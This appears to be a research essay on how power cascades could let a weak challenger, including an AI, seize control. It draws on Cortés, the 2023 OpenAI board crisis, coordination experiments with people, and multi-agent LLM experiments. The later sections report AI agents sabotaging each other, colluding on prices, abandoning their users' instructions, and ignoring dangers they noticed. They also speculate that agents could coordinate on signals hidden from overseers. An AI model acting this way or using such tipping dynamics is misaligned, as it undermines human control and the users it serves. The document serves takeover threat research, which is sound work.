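In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses the conquest of Mexico to argue that an AI system might take over the world from a weak starting position. He was responding to the assumption that a single AI would need more power than everyone else combined. The Spaniards had better weapons and more experience of conquest, but in his view neither advantage was overwhelming. They knew little about the country and were fighting among themselves. Cortés had sailed without permission and had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him.

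The Spaniards won because others joined them. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies took part in the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. If every fighter counts equally and m is 1, the ratio formula gives a rough estimate of Cortés's chances with and without the allies. His original 500 men would have had less than a 1% chance against even the smallest estimate of the Aztec army. With the allies, his chance was between 21% and 72%, depending on which estimates are right.

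In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. He must also offer a better focal point than his rivals, meaning someone people will rally to because they expect others to. Kokotajlo applies this to AI by imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end its advisers are the real rulers.

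This process could make success jump. If each victory doubled the conqueror's army, an army of 500 would reach 128,000 after eight victories, and an army of 250 would need only one more. The starting size would then matter little as long as the army was strong enough to win its first battles, but an army slightly too weak to win them would never grow. One commenter on the talk similarly suggests that once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage.

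Disease is a rival explanation, because smallpox swept through Mexico in the middle of the war. Kokotajlo at first accepted this objection and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. His third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, seized ports around the Indian Ocean without a plague or a civil war to help him. Albuquerque also relied on local allies, though his aims were narrower than Cortés's.

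Historians raise a different problem, about the allies' motives. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cites Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and looked for partners against the strongest power in their region, rather than waiting as one group for a winner. On this view, local rulers used Cortés in their own wars as much as he used them.

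Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, had strong reasons of its own to fight the Aztecs. It was an independent state that had resisted them for decades under a blockade that cut off its salt and cotton, although Kokotajlo's summary describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling. In September 1519 the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards, failed to destroy them and then allied with them. Since they had tested the Spaniards' strength first, they may have been partly joining a likely winner, but they also wanted to defeat an old enemy.

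The clearest evidence comes from the following summer, when the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan on the night of 30 June 1520 and lost hundreds of men. Cortés looked less likely to win than ever, and the Aztecs sent envoys to offer Tlaxcala an alliance against him. Some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept, but Tlaxcala stayed with Cortés and sheltered his army while it recovered. A state that cared only about being on the winning side would probably have handed him over.

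Other allies behaved more like the followers in a cascade. Towns around the lake changed sides in the first half of 1521 as Cortés won a series of smaller fights. During the siege, a Spanish assault failed, and the Aztecs captured and sacrificed dozens of Spaniards. Bernal Díaz, a soldier in Cortés's army, recalled that most of the allies went home after the Aztecs announced that the remaining Spaniards would be dead within days. The allies came back when the deadline passed and the Spaniards were still alive.

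The conquest therefore needed both kinds of ally. Tlaxcala, a longstanding enemy of the Aztecs, kept the Spanish alive when they were losing, and the towns that followed success gave them numbers once they were winning. This supports a narrower version of Kokotajlo's argument, in which a weak outsider can bring down a much stronger power if that power already has determined enemies nearby who think they can manage the outsider afterwards. Tlaxcala did receive favoured treatment under Spanish rule, but it had helped to install a power far stronger than the Aztecs it had feared.

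### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Late the following Tuesday, the company announced that he would return and that most of the directors who had removed him would leave.

The struggle over Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive was a contest for control inside a leading AI company, and the side with legal authority lost. It was not a coup, and the people who changed sides were humans, not AI systems. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and had full power to dismiss the chief executive, so it was the incumbent. Altman, who wanted his job back, was the challenger. The uncommitted parties were about 770 employees, the investors and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company and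 supplied its computing power.

Over the weekend, talks about Altman's return failed, and on Sunday night the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. A few hours later Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and OpenAI's former president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. In a letter to the board published on Monday morning, OpenAI employees said they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.

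About 500 employees, or 65% of the staff, had signed the letter when it became public. The number rose to about 650 by early afternoon, more than 700 by evening, and eventually about 740, or 96%. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was among the first to sign. As a director, he had voted three days earlier to dismiss Altman, and he now said he regretted it.

Employees had money at stake as well as loyalties. Before the crisis, OpenAI had been arranging for investors to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees with shares therefore had good reason to want him back, whatever their colleagues decided. But the shares would also lose most of their value if everyone else left, so employees had more reason to leave when others were leaving.

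Microsoft's job offer made signing much safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee would gain 1 from Altman's return and lose 3 by signing a letter that failed. By the formula for the basic global game, the letter could then succeed only if the board would give in once a quarter of the staff threatened to leave. If Microsoft's offer cuts the loss to 0.25, the letter could succeed even if the board would hold out until 80% had threatened to leave.

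The first 500 employees to sign were creating a winner, not following one. The board had just replaced Altman for the second time in three days, and although he had a new job, he had apparently lost the contest for OpenAI. The company's value lay largely in what its staff knew and could do, so a credible threat by most of them to leave took away nearly everything the board controlled. The staff did not need to predict which side would have more power, because they held most of it themselves.

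People who signed later could see that most of their colleagues already had, which made Altman's return more likely and a missing name more noticeable. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that staff had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back at once, and that some were afraid to oppose him. She was a party to the dispute, but if she is right, some of the last signatures were preference falsification, and 96% overstates how many employees privately wanted him back. The letter also said only that its signatories might resign. How many would have moved to Microsoft is unknown, because the board gave way before anyone had to choose.

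### Where following the winner fails as an explanation

In each of these struggles, the forces committed at the start were a poor guide to the result. The Afghan government had more troops than the Taliban, Cortés had almost no troops, and OpenAI's board had all the formal authority. Even in Turkey, the stronger side won partly because most of the army never joined the fight. In every case, it also mattered what people could see of each other's choices, whether through videos of surrenders, a president on television, the survival of a besieging army or a growing list of signatures.

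But the desire to join the winner explains the late movers much better than the early ones. Tlaxcala, the Turkish opposition parties and the first signatories at OpenAI all took a side while the outcome was open or their side seemed to be losing. They acted from old enmity, political interest, loyalty or money. Cascades depend on such people because there is no apparent winner to follow until somebody moves for another reason. A forecast based only on how strongly people want to be on the winning side would miss what starts a cascade.

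Some people also refuse to switch sides when the winner is obvious. One Afghan army corps in Helmand fought on for two days after the president had fled. Panjshir province held out until early September, and van Bijlert's *Afghanistan's Conflict in 2021 (1)* includes three eyewitness accounts of its last stand.

Shared shocks are harder to rule out. The American withdrawal weakened every Afghan garrison in the same months, and the threat to the share sale affected most OpenAI employees on the same day. People hit by the same shock may act alike without reacting to each other. Evidence of a cascade has to show one party reacting to another, as the Afghan soldiers did when they ran because the police had gone. At OpenAI, where most signatures arrived within hours, a shared shock and a cascade predict nearly the same pattern.

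These four cases are also famous partly because they ended decisively. By contrast, when a group of Spanish generals launched a coup in July 1936, the army and police split between the rebels and the government. Each side kept enough support to go on fighting, and the war lasted almost three years.

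## Experiments with people

In Afghanistan and at OpenAI, people's expectations of each other changed at the same time as their real prospects, so it is hard to tell which influenced them. An experimenter can change one and hold the other constant. The experiments are less realistic, though, because participants risk a few euros or a free afternoon rather than prison.

### Attacks in the laboratory

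Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the global game on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. The students sat in groups of 15 and could not communicate. In each situation they chose between a safe option and a risky "attack". The safe option paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The attack paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and a higher Y made an attack easier and more rewarding. In most sessions, a successful attack needed 10 of the 15 students when Y was 40, but only five when Y was 60.

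In 13 sessions everyone saw the true Y. In the other 12, each student saw a private estimate that could be off by up to 10 points. Every student made 160 choices and learned the results after every ten.

When everyone knows Y and the safe option pays 20, both success and failure are theoretically possible at any Y between 20 and 76. But nearly every group with common information soon settled on its own tipping point. One group failed at every Y up to 54.67 and succeeded at every Y from 56.26. All failures occurred at lower values of Y than all successes in 24 of the 26 half-sessions with common information, and in 9 of the 24 with private estimates. Even with private estimates, the range of Y in which the outcome was unclear averaged less than four points wide.

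Groups therefore went abruptly from failing to succeeding, but the threshold differed between groups with identical rules. When the safe option was worth 20 points, one group of newcomers began to succeed when an attack needed 12 of the 15 students, while another succeeded only when an attack needed eight or fewer. Like the forecaster in the first section, an outsider who knew the rules but not the group would have estimated that the odds of success rose gradually between those two thresholds.

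The theory predicted some of the tipping points well and others badly. With private estimates and a safe payoff of 20, it predicted a tipping point of about 42, and the observed average was 44. With a safe payoff of 50, it predicted 66, but groups attacked successfully from about 55. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), the published version, concludes that changes in the payoffs moved behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, and that common information brought groups closer to the outcome that was best for all of them.

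Experience also affected the tipping point. When the safe option paid 20, the tipping point was about five points lower in groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50 than in groups that had not. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that students may have learned to trust the group to coordinate in the earlier rounds, when attacks needed fewer people. Singh similarly claims that officers judge a coup's chances by how earlier coups ended.

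### What confusion does

Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Heinemann that finds only limited support for the theory's predictions of which outcome people reach. *Information quality and regime change*, by Helland, Iachan and colleagues, shows one way the theory fails. Their experiment used nearly the same game with 160 students in groups of ten. Half the groups received private estimates within 10 points of the true Y, and the other half within 20 points.

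The theory predicts that people will attack more readily when their estimates are vaguer. A failed attack always loses 20 points, but the gain from a successful one rises with Y, so a wider range of possible values makes attacking more attractive on average. The predicted cutoff, the estimate above which a student attacks, falls from 41.4 to 37.8 with vaguer estimates. In the first round, the students' observed cutoff rose from 37.1 to 42.8. This is modest evidence (p = 0.08), with only eight groups in each condition, but Helland and colleagues report that an earlier two-player experiment by Szkup and Trevino found the same reversal.

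Their explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. Suppose a one-step thinker assumes that everyone else will attack, and so attacks at almost any estimate above 20. A two-step thinker expects the others to do this. If estimates are accurate, he can be fairly sure when the others have seen a number high enough to attack, and he attacks when his own estimate is above about 34. If estimates are vague, he is less sure, and his cutoff rises to about 43.

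This model fits the reversal, but only with extra assumptions. Helland and colleagues assume that players dislike risk. Their method classifies 22% of players as perfect reasoners with that assumption and 71% without it. In the fitted model, players also ignore their type's rule in 94% of choices and instead choose by a noisy comparison of payoffs. The experiment is better evidence that confusion makes people cautious than that they reason in exactly two steps. The difference also shrank as the students gained practice, though most officials facing a coup would have had no practice.

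Confusion helps whichever side would win if everyone else did nothing, and that is not always the incumbent. In these games, an attack fails if people play safe. But when Rawlings seized power in Ghana, the soldiers who played safe stood aside and let him win.

In a real struggle, people can also watch others choose before they commit. The economist Yin-Wong Cheung studied laboratory attacks in continuous time, and 233 of 344 possible attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded more often when players could see the total the others had already bet, an effect that a cascade would need. Adding a large player also made success more likely, but making that player larger or better informed had no significant further effect. Corsetti and colleagues' theory gives more weight to the large player's information than this result supports.

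The number of parties may also matter. Heinemann and colleagues describe earlier coordination experiments in which pairs reached the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after practising on easier versions. A plot that needs two ministries may therefore be much easier to coordinate than one that needs fifteen, even if the two groups have the same total power.

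Even the look of the screen can change people's choices. Rigos (2022) had pairs of participants play an investment game and varied its display slightly. With one display, people became gradually more willing to invest as conditions improved, and their average behaviour matched the theory. With the other, their willingness jumped, and they came closer to the outcome that paid both of them most. The shape of the success curve in a real crisis might therefore depend partly on how people receive information, for example as a running estimate of the odds or as a declaration that one side has won.

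### A committed quarter

Everyone in the attack games was free to choose, but a challenger also has supporters who will never change sides. In 2018 the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues tested how many such people it takes to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people into ten online groups. Participants met in pairs, saw a picture of a face and earned money if they both gave it the same name. Once a group had agreed on a name, members planted by the researchers began to use a different one and never gave it up. These committed minorities ranged from about 15% to 35% of a group. Minorities of roughly 25% or more won over most or all of the other members, while smaller ones failed.

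A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how such a tipping point can arise. Suppose each ordinary member of a large group uses whichever name was more common in his last few encounters. Let c be the committed share, s the share of the whole group using the new name, and H(s) the chance that the new name was in the majority among the encounters a person remembers. The group settles where

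s = c + (1 − c) H(s)

The equation has the same form as the earlier toy model of a power struggle, with the committed minority in place of the challenger's core. If people remember three encounters, H(s) = 3s² − 2s³. With 10% of the group committed, the new name spreads to about 17% of the group and stops. Once the committed share passes one ninth (about 11%), everyone adopts the new name. The tipping point rises to about 17% if people remember five encounters and about 24% if they remember eleven, because people with longer memories are less likely to mistake a chance run of meetings with the minority for a change in the whole group.

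The tipping point is therefore not always a quarter of the group. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), whose own experiments use language models, reports that theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. In accounts of real social change, the tipping point ranges from 0.3% for some linguistic and political shifts to 30–40% for women in leadership positions.

The naming game also leaves out most of what makes a coup dangerous. Ordinary members did not care which name won, a mismatch cost them only a little money, and they could return to the old name in the next round. An officer who tries siding with the plotters in one conversation cannot switch back in the next. The experiment is closer to the later stages of a takeover, when officials no longer much mind who governs and just want to do the same as everyone else.

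In 2021 the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied groups whose members cared which option the group chose. During the experiment, participants' preferences gradually moved away from the established choice, until most would have been better off if the whole group had switched. But anyone who chose differently from the others paid a penalty, so nobody wanted to switch first. In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the established choice.

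Many groups stayed stuck even when participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups escaped once researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. The people who moved first tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more than the rest.

This partly answers Slee's complaint that cascade theories explain revolutions only after they happen. A threshold model can forecast a tipping point accurately if the forecaster knows what people would gain by switching and what they would lose by switching alone. Andreoni and his colleagues knew this because they had designed the payoffs, but nobody has comparable figures for the generals and ministries of a real country.

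### The Hong Kong march

The most important contrary evidence comes from a study of protest in Hong Kong, where opponents of the Chinese Communist Party's influence marched every year on 1 July. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) used the 2016 march to test whether people become keener to protest when they expect others to.

A week before the march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what percentage of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two thirds of the students that the true figure was 17%. Those who had guessed too low now expected a larger turnout, and those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked all the students whether they had gone. In total, 1,234 students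 completed all three stages.

| Students' first guess | Effect of the true figure on expected turnout | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | up 4.5 points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | down 9.5 points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

In both groups, attendance moved in the opposite direction to expected turnout. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout among fellow students lowered a student's chance of marching by about half a percentage point. They caution against taking that number too literally, because the information also affected what students expected of the rest of Hong Kong.

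The percentages are based on only 37 marchers, including 18 of the 248 students who learned that they had guessed too high and 1 of the 113 in the matching comparison group. The effect is weaker among those who had guessed too low, with 8 marchers out of 585 against 10 out of 288, but both comparisons support the same conclusion. Students trying to please a researcher would be more likely to follow the crowd than to defy it, so this common source of bias would have hidden the result rather than produced it.

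Protest in this case was a strategic substitute, and Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, a large march benefits even those supporters who stay home. If a bill will fall once 50,000 people march, a student who expects 80,000 can reasonably stay home. Second, students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Third, attending a small march is better proof of commitment. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they thought had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did.

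The first reason can also work in the opposite direction. A student who expects 10,000 marchers when 50,000 are needed has little reason to go, and news that 40,000 are coming might persuade her to join. Cantoni and colleagues accept that the effect could change sign at a different level of turnout. They also expect complements to be more likely in a single confrontation that a regime will either win or not survive, such as the Arab Spring, than in a yearly march whose participants can try again.

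Some field studies do find that protest spreads between people. Cantoni and colleagues mention research linking protest turnout to a social network in Russia, mobile phones in Africa and the participation of peers in Chile. But people also learn from phones and friends where to meet and how unpopular the government is, so these studies can't isolate the effect of expecting a crowd.

A later Hong Kong experiment, *Persistent Political Engagement*, comes closer to finding complements. The researchers indirectly paid some students to attend the 2017 march and varied how many of their classmates received the same offer. J-PAL's *The Role of Protest Experience and Social Networks in Protest Movements* reports that, in a sample of 849 students, the payment raised attendance at that march however many of their classmates received it. It raised attendance at the following year's march only if enough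 of a student's classmates had also been paid to attend the first. Going together seems to have helped keep people in the movement, which is a form of complementarity, but the effect developed over a year and a coup may be over in a night.

### Joining a march and joining a coup

People who stay at home during a successful march still enjoy the result, but an officer who stands aside from a successful coup may be purged. For this reason, Capozza argues that the fear of punishment favours strategic complements, where each person is more willing to join if they expect others to join.

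The laboratory attacks leave out this danger, because someone who stays out always keeps the safe payoff. If players who stayed out were instead fined 20 points whenever the attack succeeded, the theory's tipping point would fall from a Y of about 46 to 40 in a very large group with a safe payoff of 20. Attacks could then succeed when they needed up to two thirds of the group, compared with 57% without the fine. It is uncertain whether real people would respond this strongly, since the theory's predictions were badly wrong when the safe payoff was 50.

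Rewards for early joiners have a more mixed effect when there are only a few. If the first ten commanders to join will become ministers, the eleventh has less reason to join than if a post were still open, so the earlier commanders' decisions to join are substitutes for his. Once a challenger has given away its rewards, it must rely on potential recruits' fear of being left on the losing side.

People who would defend a government may act like the Hong Kong students, as does the citizen in the first section who leaves the defence of parliament to the crowd. A challenger could then gain supporters because others are joining it, while the incumbent loses defenders because they expect others to defend it. An incumbent can reduce this problem by giving each person a specific duty, so that a commander who stays at home knows that his post is empty and that others will notice.

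## Experiments with AI agents

In an AI takeover, many of the parties choosing sides could be AI systems, so it matters whether they also wait for one another and switch together. Researchers have begun to test this with agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Each agent is a copy of a model with its own instructions and record of past events.

### The naming game

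The closest tests to a cascade use the naming game. Centola found in this kind of experiment that a committed quarter of a human group could overturn a convention. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with groups of 24 AI agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Two randomly picked agents each choose a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent is told the rules and the results of its last five games, but not that it belongs to a group.

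The groups reached agreement anyway. With three of the four models, every agent was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 model kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

These agents had no measurable preference in their first game, but they treated M and Q differently after mixed results. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q next only 45% of the time. Groups therefore tended to settle on M, although testing a new agent on its own would have shown no bias.

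### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then filled every agent's memory with one letter and introduced a committed minority that always played the other. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

Two years later, Flint and colleagues from the same group mapped these differences in detail in *Indirect tipping*. They tested every pair of eight words for emotions in both directions, using small models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek. The committed agents played by the usual rules, and their partners could not identify them. The critical share varied from run to run in small groups, so the researchers built a mathematical model of how agents respond to each possible memory and used it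 to calculate the result for a very large group.

In DeepSeek groups, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. For another pair of words, the figures were closer, at 21% and 29%. With a third pair, the group dropped one word on its own, and no committed minority of any size could bring it back. In some Llama groups, a tiny minority could make the group abandon the established word, but the group never settled on the replacement.

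A slight preference in each agent is enough to produce large gaps like these. In the earlier model of a committed minority, ordinary members remember three encounters and use whichever name was more common, so the tipping point is 11% in both directions. In an invented variation, members slightly favour one name, choosing it one time in five even when two of the three encounters went against it. A committed 3% can then establish the favoured name, but replacing it takes 15%. If members choose the favoured name more than a third of the time in those cases, a few stray choices of it are enough to displace the other name.

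The lean can also remove the jump. If members gave up the favoured name only when all three encounters went against it, use of the other name would rise gradually with the committed share, which would have to reach two thirds to convert everyone.

In a struggle for power, this would mean that the tipping point depends on who the challenger is as well as how strong it is. A population of AI agents might hold out against one challenger and give way quickly to another of the same strength. Flint and colleagues also found that a committed group can sometimes do better by moving the population to an intermediate convention first, and then to its goal. Some changes that were impossible directly became possible this way, but fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate reduced the total commitment needed.

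### Copies that choose alike

Agents in the naming game need many rounds to agree, but copies of one model often agree without any contact. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some had no reason to match anyone, some earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and some earned one for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

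| Partners | No reward for matching | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Much of this agreement is habit, but some of it comes from reasoning about the partner. The models chose 1 about 6% of the time when they could name any positive number, and 79% of the time when they had to match another model. Pairs of different models match less often than pairs of the same model, but still more often than pairs of people.

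*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered similar matching questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family matched each other more often, and longer reasoning did not help.

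Human plotters need a broadcast or a meeting to create common knowledge. Agents that can predict each other's choices may need it less, and might settle on a signal that the officials watching them would not recognise.

The same uniformity appears in less artificial tasks. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once.

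In a pricing game, Anthropic told three to eight AI sellers to maximise their own profits. The sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. They still matched each other's prices exactly without one, by watching the public listings. Anthropic warns that a system in which every agent makes the same bet is more prone to sudden collapse. It expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and will not all be copies of Claude.

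### Why similar agents may switch together

Agents built on the same model, with similar instructions and evidence, probably have similar thresholds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that agents' opinions hardly change under light pressure from their peers, then shift sharply as the pressure grows. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so when only a minority disagreed. If an organisation ran all its agents on one of these models, their thresholds would be close together, but how high they were would depend heavily on which model it used.

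Near-identical agents have thresholds so close together that they can meet the jump condition with a small share of the power, or help a more varied group to meet it. In the toy model, officials with 60% of all power and a threshold spread of 0.3 fell short of a jump because the product of their power and peak density was only 0.8, and it must exceed 1. If AI agents hold another 10% of the power, with thresholds centred on the same point and a spread of only 0.05, their product is also 0.8. The combined total is then 1.6, which meets the condition.

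When the challenger's core passes about 0.18, its chance of winning now jumps from 42% to 76%. If the agents' thresholds were as varied as the officials', there would be no jump. In this invented case, agents holding a tenth of the power are enough to put a jump in a smooth curve, because they move together and their move leads many of the officials to join.

Research on how agents form a consensus leads to a similar condition. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, a 2026 paper on simulating large groups of agents, builds on a result by De Marzo, Castellano and García. As *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) states it, an agent that sees its peers' opinions adopts a given opinion with probability

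P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is that opinion's lead, meaning the share of peers who hold it minus the share who don't, and β measures how strongly the agent responds. When the lead is small, the next round's lead is about β times as large. If β is 1.5, a lead of two percentage points grows to three points and the group moves towards agreement, but if β is below 1, the lead shrinks and the group stays divided. β falls as the group grows, because agents find it harder to spot a slight majority in a long list of opinions. But they recognise a three-to-one majority however long the list is. In a very large population, a challenger might therefore need a clear early lead.

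Agents with similar thresholds can also all hold out together. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all copies of one model. The bank could survive if they left their money in, but each withdrawal forced it to sell assets at a loss, which gave the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. The bank failed in 77% of the runs, with five runs for each of seven models.

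The results were often all or nothing. The bank failed every time with four of the models and never failed with DeepSeek's. If the bank had had the same 23% chance of surviving each run regardless of the model, its chance of surviving all five runs with any given model would have been less than one in a thousand. But a model's stability in one crisis may not carry over to another. In a second game, where lenders decided in turn whether to renew a loan, the DeepSeek groups failed all five times.

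When Fu and colleagues let the depositors form coalitions whose members promised to leave their money in, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Across the games, groups that had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% for groups that had committed 10% or less. An incumbent in the toy model similarly gains by securing firm commitments before a struggle starts. However, the simulation enforced every promise, and an incumbent that is losing control may be unable to enforce the promises made to it.

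A new version of a model could change all its agents' thresholds at once. Flint and colleagues point out that changing the models in a population could create new weaknesses. A government that had tested how its agents respond to a crisis would have to test them again after each update.

### Following an early lead

A side with no real advantage can win through a cascade if early choices influence later ones strongly enough. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent chose four songs from a list of 48 unfamiliar titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song had already received in their group.

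When agents could see the counts, their group's choices drifted far from what agents recommended independently, and different groups of the same model often favoured different songs. When the list also ranked songs by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models. On average, the drift was four times as large as in a similar experiment with people, although the people listened to a different set of songs. The agents got no reward for agreeing with each other.

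More capable models followed the crowd less, and OpenAI's GPT-5 drifted about as far as people did. An early lead may therefore sway the best models less than most of these results suggest. But in the bank-run experiments, several recent models withdrew their money every time. Depositors had good reason to fear being last, and more capable models would still have that reason. Greater capability may reduce imitation without reducing side-switching that benefits the switcher.

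More capable agents also seem better at recognizing false reports. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between options using reports from four scouts, without being warned that one of them sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%. A challenger that tried to bring about its victory by falsely reporting it would find an agent like Mythos 5 harder to fool, at least if honest reports were still reaching the agent.

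AI agents decide less well when the facts are split among them than when one agent has them all. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option. Each agent also had private facts, and these together pointed to the right option. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Agents in different ministries might together have enough evidence to see that a coup was failing, and still conclude that it was succeeding.

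### Agents with opposing orders

Copies of one model do not always end up on the same side. Anthropic had three copies rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

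With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had shut the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Some runs ended when all but one agent gave up. Anthropic found that more capable models were not consistently more cooperative and could use force more quickly.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the program ran fastest. The losers then handed over control and abandoned their own users' instructions. This is the closest any of these experiments came to an agent accepting a winner, but the agents had agreed on the contest beforehand, and one of them had looked for a test it was likely to win. A shared model matters less to the jump condition when the agents have conflicting orders, so a thousand copies working for a thousand different users may not act as one bloc.

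Agents can also affect a struggle by doing nothing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program could not both catch nearly every case and keep costs low. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by a team of nine agents than for programs built by one agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap was only three points.

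Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a danger they had noticed. Across the models, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give the team written safety goals and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

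The teams resemble the Hong Kong students who stayed at home when they expected a larger march, and the remedy resembles giving each defender of a government a specific post. But the causes may differ. Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents learn to stay within their assigned tasks, which is usually sensible, so an agent that ignored a danger may have been following its instructions rather than relying on others to act. Either way, a challenger could benefit if thousands of agents noticed signs of a coup and none thought it was their job to report them.

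### The experiment still missing

No published experiment appears to test whether AI agents join the likely winner of a seizure of power. Some studies cover part of the problem. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents choose whether to attack each other, and having more than two players raises the chance of war by 16 percentage points. But the first attack ends the game, so no agent can wait and then join the stronger side. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tests models' advice on whether a state should join a strong power or resist it, not the models' own choice of side. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies Singh's work on coups to AI systems in government, but as a threat model, which describes how civilian control could fail.

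Agents in the naming game, like the people in the human version, have no side to be loyal to and no punishment to fear. Many of the models are also small and far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Even when an experiment includes hidden dissent, the instructions can produce the result. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 55% to 65% of GPT-4o mini agents publicly went along with a policy they privately opposed. This looks like preference falsification, but the agents had instructions to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

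A better test would give agents a lawful government to serve and a challenger with no right to rule, and vary only the challenger's reported chance of winning. If agents began to obey the challenger once the odds reached some level, the experiment would directly measure their thresholds and how similar those thresholds are across copies of one model. Agents that refused however high the odds would have no threshold, and their power would count as part of the incumbent's core in the toy model.

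## Would officials, soldiers and firms join?

People still command armies, run ministries and own data centres. A challenger using AI would have to win over enough of them, persuade them to stand aside or do without them. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could help.

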